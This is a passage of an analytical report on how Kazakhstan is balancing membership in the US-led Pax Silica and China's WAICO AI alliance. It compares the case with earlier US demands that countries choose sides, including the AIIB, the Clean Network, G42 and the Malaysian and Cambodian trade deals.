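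Kazakhstan's AI software is safer than its hardware if relations with Washington deteriorate. Developers can keep using the weights that Meta published. Teachers could lose their OpenAI licences overnight, but schools could switch to another chatbot more easily than a data centre could replace its processors.

The project in Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-generating city in the north, is the largest and the most exposed. In June the AI ministry and the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data centre developer that works with Nvidia. Madiyev put the planned investment at $10 billion. By July crews were digging the foundations, and on 2 October Kazakhtelecom and Firebird's local company signed an initial agreement to build a data centre. Madiyev planned to open 186 megawatts of capacity in 2027, and later phases could expand the site to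 one gigawatt by 2033.

The $10 billion is still mostly a plan. The government has also said that the wider project attracted more than $10 billion of foreign investment but, as The Times of Central Asia pointed out, it has not explained whether this is the same money. Kazakh and Chinese organisations announced more than 70 documents worth over $15 billion during Tokayev's July visit, but some are memoranda that do not commit anyone to spending.

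Electricity could create a third dependence. The project's first two facilities, as planned in July, would have a combined capacity of 250 megawatts. Running at full load all year, they would use:

250 megawatts × 8,760 hours = 2.19 billion kilowatt-hours.

Kazakhstan imported nearly 1.5 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity from Russia in 2025 to cover a shortage. Unless it builds new power stations in time, a project meant to balance the United States and China could make the country rely more on Russia.

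The Ekibastuz site also has both American and Chinese partners, including the Chinese cable maker Hengtong. In December 2021, the US Commerce Department put some of Hengtong's subsidiaries on a trade blacklist for trying to obtain American goods for China's military. Washington could therefore object to Hengtong's role even if it accepted Kazakhstan's WAICO membership.

### Silence about the letter

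Kazakh officials had not commented by 26 August, according to Eurasianet, and still had not by 9 November, according to Alekeyev. Silence was reasonable because Washington had not sent the letter, and a public reply would have turned a leaked draft into an open dispute and forced Kazakhstan to take a position early. *Kazakhstan Prepares for China Investment Forum While Pursuing U.S. AI Ties* (2026), published by The Times of Central Asia on 10 September, reported that there was no public evidence that Kazakhstan had received the demand, and that the country had not announced it was reconsidering its place in Pax Silica.

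American officials may have raised the subject in private. Azattyq Asia repeated a report from the news site Cronos.Asia that Paul Kapur, the US assistant secretary of state for South and Central Asia, visited Astana in late August. Kapur reportedly expressed concern that Kazakhstan was taking part in two "mutually exclusive" initiatives (in translation). This second-hand account does not include the Kazakh reply.

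Tokayev came closest to answering in an interview with Xinhua, shortly before a regional summit in Bishkek. He said AI should not become an "instrument of geopolitical confrontation and pressure", noted that Kazakhstan had helped found WAICO, and described his approach as close to China's. The Times of Central Asia found no established link between these remarks and the American draft. He had made similar remarks in Shanghai in July, before Reuters reported the letter, so the interview is better read as a statement of general policy than as a reply.

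The same caution applies to Kazakhstan's agreements with China. On 18 August, four days after the Reuters story, the two countries' academies of sciences agreed to build an AI platform that would analyse research papers, suggest hypotheses and help to plan experiments. Eurasianet took this as a sign that Kazakhstan would not give in to the American demand. But the academies had probably been preparing the agreement for more than four days, so it is weak evidence of a decision to defy Washington. It does show that the government was willing to be seen signing with China that week.

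### An offer to Washington

On 2 October, Kazakhstan's President Tokayev proposed the voluntary AI safety accord that Trump and six technology companies had signed three days earlier as a model for the world (Bulatkulova, 2026, *Tokayev Urges AI-Driven Industrial Transformation, Proposes 'Washington Model' for Global AI Governance*). He also invited other countries to discuss safe AI under UN auspices, Aq Zhaiyq reported. Kazakhstan planned to present its position on international AI regulation at the G20 summit (Jas Alash, 2026, *Қазақстан G20 саммитінде ЖИ-ді халықаралық реттеу жөніндегі өз ұстанымын ұсынады*, in Kazakh). Trump had personally invited Tokayev to the summit, which the United States is hosting in Miami in December.

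Kazakhstan's proposal complimented Trump and required almost no sacrifice, since the country did not have to give up any Chinese partner. The proposal's reference to the UN also suits Beijing, which presents WAICO as supporting the UN's work.

Kazakhstan has a practical interest in the accord too. Its AI law makes the owners of AI systems responsible for labelling synthetic text, images and voices. As Alekeyev notes, American companies that signed the accord own most of the popular systems, so Kazakhstan has to negotiate with them to make the law work.

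In Alekeyev's view, Kazakhstan offers Washington a place to promote its rules and Beijing an active member for its new institution. On 6 November, Tokayev turned to a third forum, hosting a meeting in Kazakhstan on AI security with King Abdullah II of Jordan. It was the first Central Asian meeting of the Aqaba Process, a series of security talks that Jordan started in 2015.

None of this addresses the American objection, because Kazakhstan would remain in WAICO. The offer could still work if the White House values public support for Trump's accord more than the State Department values exclusivity.

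### Uzbekistan and other governments

Uzbekistan responded more openly than Kazakhstan. On 24 August Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to President Shavkat Mirziyoyev, told a technology forum in Tashkent that American companies offered the most advanced chips and models, while China offered open-source models at much lower prices. "And we would like to have access to both," he said. Eurasianet, which took the remarks from the Uzbek news site Gazeta.uz, called them a veiled plea for Washington to drop its us-or-them approach. Khodjaev did not mention the letter in the quoted remarks.

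The letter is probably not addressed to Uzbekistan. In July Reuters reported, citing a person familiar with the US position, that Kazakhstan was the only one of WAICO's 29 founders to have signed the AI Opportunity Statement. Uzbekistan therefore had no Pax Silica membership for Khodjaev to defend. His concern makes more sense as a worry that the US would tie chip access to WAICO membership, because Uzbekistan could then lose access to American chips without receiving a letter.

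Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil are founders of WAICO, so by that account none of them signed the American statement, and the draft did not require an answer from them. They decided to join WAICO a month before the leak, so the decision cannot have been a response to it. Vietnam also joined before the leak, on 31 July. Serbia is a member too, but membership alone doesn't show what its government thinks of the American demand.

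WAICO's growth is equally weak evidence of defiance, because at least five of the nine new members signed two weeks before Reuters reported the letter. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 38 members on 19 August, one more than SESEC listed. This suggests that the Reuters story did not lead to a rush of withdrawals in its first few days.

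Singapore, South Korea and the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. Singapore moved closer to Washington without turning down its invitation to join WAICO. Postponing that decision has not hurt Singapore so far, but it can keep doing so only while neither power sets a deadline.

The European Union has not had to refuse WAICO either. The European Commission said on 23 October that the EU had received no formal invitation to join, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026).

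### Four ways to respond, and what they cost

A government can keep both memberships, join one group while working informally with the other side, choose one side, or try to build the technology at home. Most countries mix these approaches.

Keeping ties to both sides is difficult for Kazakhstan because its government has to reassure the US and China at once, and each large project can become a test of loyalty.

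Kazakhstan could also give up full membership for a looser status. It chose a looser status in BRICS, the group of emerging economies that includes Russia and China, though both countries wanted it to join. In 2024 Tokayev's press secretary said Kazakhstan would not apply in the near future, and in January 2025 it became a partner country instead, as Kassenova recounts. Pax Silica already has observers, including Canada, and WAICO's Council can admit them too. But Tokayev has offered to host WAICO's first meeting, so leaving to become an observer would now be embarrassing.

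Uzbekistan has joined WAICO but works informally with the American side, and can still buy American products when the rules allow. This weakens its position in Washington, because it has no place in Pax Silica's investment projects and no say in its plans. The UAE belongs to Pax Silica but trades heavily with China, and it has obtained better access to American chips than many other members.

Malaysia's experience shows that informal ties can restrict a country. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on Huawei chips, and the government withdrew the statement almost immediately. Two months later Malaysia began to require permits for anyone re-exporting American AI chips. Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO existed at that point, but Malaysia's dependence on American processors already limited what it could say and buy.

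Australia has chosen the American side, at least on sensitive technology. It barred Huawei and ZTE from its 5G networks in 2018, banned DeepSeek from federal government devices in February 2025 and was among the first to sign the Pax Silica Declaration. The 5G ban left telecoms companies without two competitive suppliers, which probably raised their costs. Even as a close American ally, Australia has not extended this choice to its whole economy and still trades heavily with China.

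South Korea, already a major maker of memory chips, has gone furthest in building its own AI. In August 2025 its government chose five teams, including ones led by Naver, SK Telecom and LG, to develop Korean AI models. But that October Nvidia announced it would supply more than 260,000 processors to the South Korean government and companies. Developing its own models gave the country more control over its software and increased its demand for American hardware.

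Kazakhstan has tried a cheaper version by adapting Meta's model weights to Kazakh. That is enough for chatbots and public services, but it cannot replace imported processors. The political scientist Zamir Karazhanov told The Times of Central Asia that Kazakhstan does not yet have the technology to be independent. By building at home, a country of about 20 million people can reduce what a foreign supplier can take away, but it still needs foreign suppliers.

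### Does hedging bring leverage or distrust?

The argument for leverage is that each power will offer better terms if it knows the customer can go to the other. This works only if the customer has something both powers want. Kazakhstan does. Besides its minerals, it supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors in 2025, second only to Canada, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). Turkish think tank ANKASAM's *Kazakhstan's Multi-Vector Foreign Policy in Artificial Intelligence* also attributes the country's new importance to its resources and location.

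Hedging also protects Kazakhstan if one partner loses interest. Kassenova points out that China became Kazakhstan's largest single trading partner in 2023, with 22% of its trade, and that cutting those ties is not an option. The United States is far away and has been less attentive. No sitting American president or vice-president had visited Kazakhstan by April 2026, and Congress had still not lifted a Cold War trade restriction from 1974. Kazakhstan would therefore take a large risk if it gave up Chinese partners in return for American promises.

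Kazakhstan's nuclear power programme shows how hedging can weaken a country's bargaining position. In 2025 the government gave its first nuclear plant to Russia's Rosatom and the next two to China's CNNC. It said it judged the bids only on cost and technology, but Kassenova argues that politics clearly played a part, because rejecting Rosatom would have risked offending Moscow. A government that shares out contracts to avoid giving offence benefits less from competition than one free to pick the best bid.

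Those who distrust hedging worry that a partner with close Chinese ties could be a weak point in Pax Silica even if its government means well. The Times of Central Asia called Washington's concern understandable. It also suggested that asking what Kazakhstan has agreed to do through WAICO, and whether this affects any particular Pax Silica project, is more useful than asking whether Kazakhstan belongs to both groups.

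Two studies suggest that Kazakhstan's technology ties are less balanced than its diplomacy. The German Marshall Fund's *Russia and China in Central Asia's Technology Stack* (2025) found that Chinese digital projects were making Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan more dependent on Beijing. ANKASAM's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Multi-Vector Policy in Central Asia* concluded that the region's efforts to balance its partners had not yet led to real diversification, and that China still dominated its digital sector.

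That criticism applies more to Kazakhstan's mobile networks and city cameras than to its AI computing. Huawei helps build the mobile networks, and the Chinese company Dahua is a partner in video surveillance and traffic control. But both national supercomputers use American processors, and American companies such as Cisco supply the core of Kazakhtelecom's network. Kassenova adds that the authorities trust American companies more with sensitive information. Kazakhstan may therefore already keep the two sides' technology apart where security matters most, although Ekibastuz would make this harder.

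Events since August give little support to the distrust argument. The United States had not announced any penalty by November, and Firebird went ahead with its agreement at Ekibastuz in October.

But the same events do not show that belonging to both groups brought leverage. Most of the American deals came before WAICO existed. Nvidia and the other technology companies signed their partnerships in November 2025, and Firebird signed its framework agreements in June 2026. The October agreement followed from the June ones. Beijing's October promise to make technology exports easier covers all WAICO members, including those with no American alternative. Neither power has publicly improved an offer to Kazakhstan to outbid the other.

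Pressure may also be less effective than Washington hopes. Sanchez told Azattyq Asia that it could easily backfire, and that on some issues Kazakhstan would not choose Washington over Beijing. He thought the government might try to negotiate and explain why it wanted good relations with both. In the Astana Times article *Experts: Kazakhstan's AI Balancing Could Challenge Old Logic of Geopolitical Rivalry*, Haidar (2026) suggested that AI might make trust and compatible systems as important as alignment. That would suit Kazakhstan, but American officials would have to agree that a partner in both groups can be trusted.

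The processors for Ekibastuz will be a harder test. Exporters will probably need American licences to ship them, and Madiyev wants the first capacity running in 2027. If the Commerce Department approves a large shipment while Kazakhstan remains in WAICO, other governments will have good reason to think they can keep ties to both sides. A long delay would be less conclusive, since an ordinary security review could also cause one.

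## Have earlier demands to choose between Washington and Beijing worked?

Earlier American demands to choose between Washington and Beijing have had mixed results. The clearest success was with the Emirati company G42, which dropped its Chinese suppliers in return for American chips and a Microsoft investment. Washington failed most clearly in 2015, when most of its allies joined the Chinese-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank against its wishes. The draft letter, as reported, looks more like the bank case, because Washington would be asking governments to stay out of an organisation while threatening little if they refuse.

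### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, 2015

Xi Jinping proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in October 2013 to lend for roads, power lines and other public works. The Obama administration had misgivings about the bank's transparency, governance and overlap with existing lenders, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Washington was lobbying allies not to join.

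President Obama denied pressing allies to stay away and said he was only wary of the bank's lending standards, according to The Washington Times (2015). His denial is hard to reconcile with the White House's public complaint about Britain's "constant accommodation" of China. The economist Joseph Stiglitz (2015) wrote that the United States had covertly pressured countries around the world.

China set a deadline of 31 March 2015 for countries that wanted to be founding members of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Britain applied on 12 March, according to the Stimson Center. France, Germany and Italy followed within a week, according to Brookings' *Dividing the West*. Australia and South Korea, which had first held back, also applied. The bank began with 57 founding members. The United States, Japan and Canada were the only G7 countries not among them, and Canada joined in 2018.

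Washington offered its allies no reward for staying out of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) and threatened no penalty beyond its displeasure. Joining gave them a say in the bank's rules and some goodwill from Beijing. The World Economic Forum's *What does the AIIB mean for the US?* (2015) attributed Britain's decision to join to its need for Chinese investment.

The bank had approved about 110 members by 2024. It made three of its first four loans jointly with established development banks, and in March 2022 it suspended its work in Russia and Belarus. But China has about 26% of the votes, enough to block major decisions, and Canada froze its ties in 2023 after a Canadian employee alleged that the Chinese Communist Party dominated the bank. The allies' later doubts partly support Washington's original warning, but they did not lead to a general withdrawal.

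### The Clean Network and Huawei, 2020

The Clean Network was a State Department campaign to keep Huawei, ZTE and other Chinese suppliers out of 5G networks, cloud services, apps and undersea cables. Keith Krach ran it from essentially the same post now held by Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica. Byrappa, Buzna and Kováts of the Hungarian Institute of International Affairs call it a direct precursor to Pax Silica and say it eventually included more than 60 countries, among them 27 NATO members and 26 EU states.

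Members of the Clean Network got a place in a trusted group and occasionally money. In January 2021 a US government lender agreed to provide Ecuador with up to $3.5 billion, partly to repay debts to China, and Ecuador joined the network. Two years later, Ecuador signed a free-trade agreement with China.

Many governments signed up to the campaign without removing any equipment. Brazil endorsed its principles in November 2020 and held a 5G auction a year later without banning Huawei. In June 2023 the European Commission said only ten of the EU's 27 members had used their powers to restrict or exclude high-risk 5G suppliers.

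US export controls, rather than lobbying, led Britain to exclude Huawei from its 5G networks. In January 2020 Britain decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of these networks, despite heavy American lobbying. In May the US Commerce Department restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. Two months later Britain banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of 2020 and told operators to remove the rest by the end of 2027. British officials said they could no longer vouch for the security of Huawei's products if the company had to replace parts based on American technology.

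Compliance could be expensive. Sweden excluded Huawei from its 5G networks in October 2020, and the following year the Swedish supplier Ericsson's share of a large China Mobile contract fell from about 11% to 2%.

The bans in Europe were tightening by 2025 and early 2026. German operators had agreed to remove Huawei and ZTE parts from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026 and to replace the Chinese management software in the rest by the end of 2029. Spain cancelled a €10 million contract for Huawei equipment in August 2025. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed making it compulsory to remove high-risk suppliers, six years after first recommending restrictions.

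In Southeast Asia, by contrast, some operators were turning to Chinese suppliers. The Malaysian operator U Mobile chose Huawei and ZTE for the country's second 5G network in 2025. Operators in Vietnam had largely avoided both companies, but a consortium that included Huawei won a 5G contract there in April 2025, weeks after President Trump announced a 46% tariff on Vietnamese goods. The timing does not prove that the tariff caused the decision.

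### G42's break with Chinese suppliers, 2023–24

G42, an Abu Dhabi company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. American officials worried that advanced chips, or what G42 learned from using them, would reach China, and could refuse the export licences the company needed.

In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work closely with both sides. Two months later, G42's investment fund said it had sold its Chinese holdings. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also signed a security agreement worked out with the US and UAE governments.

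The reward did not come until November 2025, nearly two years after Xiao's statement, when the Commerce Department announced that G42 could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors. The UAE's much easier access since July 2026 has several causes, and G42's break with its Chinese suppliers is at most one of them.

The break was also limited. Washington got a company to change its suppliers but did not make the UAE leave any group. According to news reports, another Abu Dhabi investor overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon took over the fund that had held the Chinese stakes. Emirati mobile operators kept their Huawei equipment. The UAE joined BRICS on 1 January 2024, between Xiao's statement and the Microsoft deal.

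Washington had earlier demanded that the UAE remove Huawei from its mobile networks before it could buy F-35 fighter jets. In December 2021 the UAE suspended talks on the purchase, days after ordering 80 Rafale jets from France. The Rafale was a reasonable alternative to the F-35, but G42 had no comparable alternative to Nvidia's chips.

### The trade agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia, 2025

On 26 October 2025 the United States signed Agreements on Reciprocal Trade with Malaysia and Cambodia. The Council on Foreign Relations calls their focus on economic security the most novel feature of such deals. The table gives the main alignment clauses, taken from the World Trade Institute's *Malaysia* and *Cambodia*, which reproduce the agreements.

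| Subject | Malaysia | Cambodia |
|---|---|---|
| US import restrictions on another country | Must respond with a measure of "equivalent restrictive effect" or agree a timetable, to address a shared security concern | Must take "similar measures" that do not infringe its sovereign interests |
| US export controls | Must "align with all unilateral export controls in force" | Must align "on a case-by-case basis", when asked |
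| New trade deals with others | Washington may end the agreement over a deal with a country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests", if consultations fail | Washington may end the agreement if it considers that the deal undermines it or threatens security |
| New digital trade agreements | Must consult Washington first if essential US interests are at stake | Same |

In return, Malaysia's tariff was to fall from 25% to 19%, according to The Vibes, a Malaysian news site. The law firm Baker Botts noted that the partner countries took on the vast majority of the obligations, while the US mostly made soft promises to "work with" them.

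Under both agreements, if Washington decides that the partner is cooperating on shared security issues, it "may take such cooperation into account in administering" its export controls. Malaysia could therefore hope for easier chip licences, but Washington has not promised any. The clause does not mention membership of any group.

#### Do the clauses cover WAICO?

Joining WAICO would probably not breach either agreement. Nothing in the main text of either one restricts joining an international organisation. The termination clauses cover new bilateral free-trade or preferential economic agreements. WAICO is multilateral, and the published summaries of its agreement do not mention tariff cuts or other trade preferences.

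Washington would have a slightly better argument against Cambodia, because Cambodia's agreement lets the United States judge whether a deal undermines it. In October, three months after Cambodia joined WAICO, China promised to make technology exports easier for members. That could look like an economic preference, but the promise is in Beijing's own draft rules, not in a new agreement that Cambodia signed.

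Later work by WAICO could still conflict with the clauses. If that work led to a digital trade agreement, both countries might have to consult Washington first. Malaysia has also promised to let in, without extra testing, American goods that meet US or international standards, so it could not require a WAICO certificate for an American server.

None of this would stop Washington from acting. Either side can end the Malaysian agreement with 180 days' notice, or the Cambodian one with six months' notice, without giving a reason.

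#### Are the agreements in force?

Malaysia's trade pact with the US was not in force in June 2026, when The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026) described it as unratified. Malaysia's trade ministry explained in Malay Mail's *Malaysia-US trade pact to take effect only after exchange of ratification notices* (2026) that the pact takes effect only after both governments exchange written notices that they have finished their legal procedures. They do not appear to have done so by late November.

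Malaysia seems not to have formally left its trade deal with the US. On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs on which the deal rested, and Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, then called the deal "null and void". Stock, in *Malaysia and the United States*, took this to mean that Malaysia had formally left. But the risk consultancy RANE (2026) found that neither side had given formal notice of termination, and a US official said the same in The Diplomat's *Malaysia Has Not Informed US of Withdrawal From Trade Deal* (2026). In November Johari himself was relying on the deal's 19% rate in talks with Washington.

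It is less clear whether Cambodia's agreement has taken effect. It does so once both governments have notified each other that their procedures are complete. In July 2026 Deputy Prime Minister Sun Chanthol cited the agreement as an achievement, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia, U.S. Discuss Trade and Investment Cooperation* (2026), but the state news agency did not report that it had taken effect.

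#### What the two countries got

The Supreme Court ruling removed most of the reason to comply. Washington replaced the emergency tariffs with a flat 10% on imports from all countries. For five months, Malaysia therefore faced a lower rate than the 19% it had made concessions to get, and the same rate as countries that had conceded nothing. On 24 July, Washington imposed new tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on 60 economies. Malaysia's rate was 10%, but *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* (Yusof, 2026) reported that this rate depended on promised forced-labour reforms, which are unrelated to WAICO.

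Joining WAICO brought no visible penalty. On 27 July, eleven days after countries signed WAICO's founding agreement, Sun Chanthol said that Cambodia, Malaysia, Indonesia and Bangladesh would be able to export set quantities of textiles made with American materials to the United States without tariffs (Agence Kampuchea Presse, *Cambodia Among Four Countries Eligible for Three-Year Zero Tariff*, 2026). Three of those four countries are founding members of WAICO.

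In November the Office of the US Trade Representative proposed additional tariffs of up to 18% on Malaysian goods and said the rate might go to 25%. Malaysiakini headlined Johari's response *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026). Cambodia also faces a proposed 18% tariff, according to Kiripost's *US Pledges to Strengthen Ties with Cambodia Amid Imposing New 18% Tariff*. The stated reason is excess manufacturing capacity, which USTR (2026) found in 14 economies. The Malaysian text allows such tariffs because it leaves each side free to impose new ones against unfair trade. But a government that accepted the alignment clauses to get a predictable tariff has not received one.

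### What separates success from failure

The table applies four tests to these cases and to two versions of the draft letter.

| Case | Cost of refusing | Main alternative | Can Washington check? | Did Washington keep its own rule? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIIB | Displeasure | Existing lenders, but no founder's seat | Easily | Yes, it stayed out | Failed |
| Clean Network | Low until the 2020 chip rule | Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung for Huawei | Partly | Slowly | Mixed |
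| G42 | Loss of the best chips | None of similar quality | Partly, through Microsoft and the security agreement | Mostly, after delays | Largely worked |
| Malaysia and Cambodia | Higher tariffs, until the court ruling | Other export markets | With difficulty | No stable tariff | Little so far |
| Draft letter with symbolic exclusion | Future projects | Direct deals with investors | Easily | Doubtful | Not sent |
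| Draft letter with linkage | Chips or models | Chinese models, but few Chinese chips | Easily | Doubtful | Not announced |

The best-fitting explanation for why some demands worked and others failed is the value of what Washington could withhold. G42 needed American chips for its main business, while a government that joined the AIIB risked little more than a diplomatic complaint. The draft letter, as reported, is closer to the AIIB case, because Pax Silica has not yet given members much that they would miss.

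Substitutes can make an American demand easier to meet or easier to refuse. European operators could comply by replacing Huawei with Ericsson or Nokia, while the UAE could refuse and buy the Rafale instead of the F-35. In the case of the draft letter, Chinese open-weight models weaken any threat to cut off American ones, but China cannot yet supply enough advanced chips. Washington also has not offered to replace the training and technology sharing that WAICO members would give up, and these may matter more to a poorer country than access to Pax Silica.

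Washington could easily check compliance with the draft letter, since WAICO membership is public. But AIIB membership was public too, and the US demand that allies stay out of it failed. Membership also shows little about the risk that worries American officials. Kazakhstan could leave WAICO and keep Huawei in its mobile networks, or stay in and run its most sensitive computing entirely on American equipment. G42's promises were harder to verify, but they covered the equipment itself.

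The trade clauses have the opposite problem, because they cover conduct that matters but is hard to police. IELP Blog's *Some Questions about the Cambodia and Malaysia Trade Deals* (2025) raised the question of whether the two governments intended to carry out the ban on forced-labour imports in both agreements or were hoping for weak enforcement. The same question applies to the promise to follow American export controls.

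Washington has often been slow to cut the kind of Chinese ties it asks others to cut. In 2018 Trump lifted a ban on American sales to ZTE that was about to put the company out of business, and said he had done so partly as a favour to Xi. Congress told small American telecoms companies to replace their Huawei and ZTE equipment but did not provide the last $3 billion of the cost until December 2024. Partners asked to avoid Chinese ties in AI can point out that Washington has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. A country thinking of leaving WAICO would want some assurance that the United States would still value the sacrifice a year later.

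### Why four cases are weak evidence

These cases are well known because they were dramatic. They may understate how often pressure works, because governments that quietly dropped a Chinese project after a call from Washington leave little public trace. The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. The AIIB case involved rich allies and a Chinese economy much smaller than today's, while G42 is a single company that wanted to expand with American technology.

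The results also depend on when and how one measures them. In January 2021 the Clean Network had more than 60 members and looked like a major success. Two years later it seemed to have had little real effect, but by 2026 the European Union was considering a compulsory version of what the campaign had wanted.

None of the four cases involved a government leaving an organisation, as the US would be asking Kazakhstan to do in the letter. A closer case is Panama, which announced in February 2025 that it was leaving China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of infrastructure projects abroad, after Trump had threatened to take back the Panama Canal and his secretary of state had visited. Replacing the AIIB case with Panama's would make the American record look much better. It would also suggest that such demands work when the threat is severe, and the reported draft contains no threat on that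 scale.
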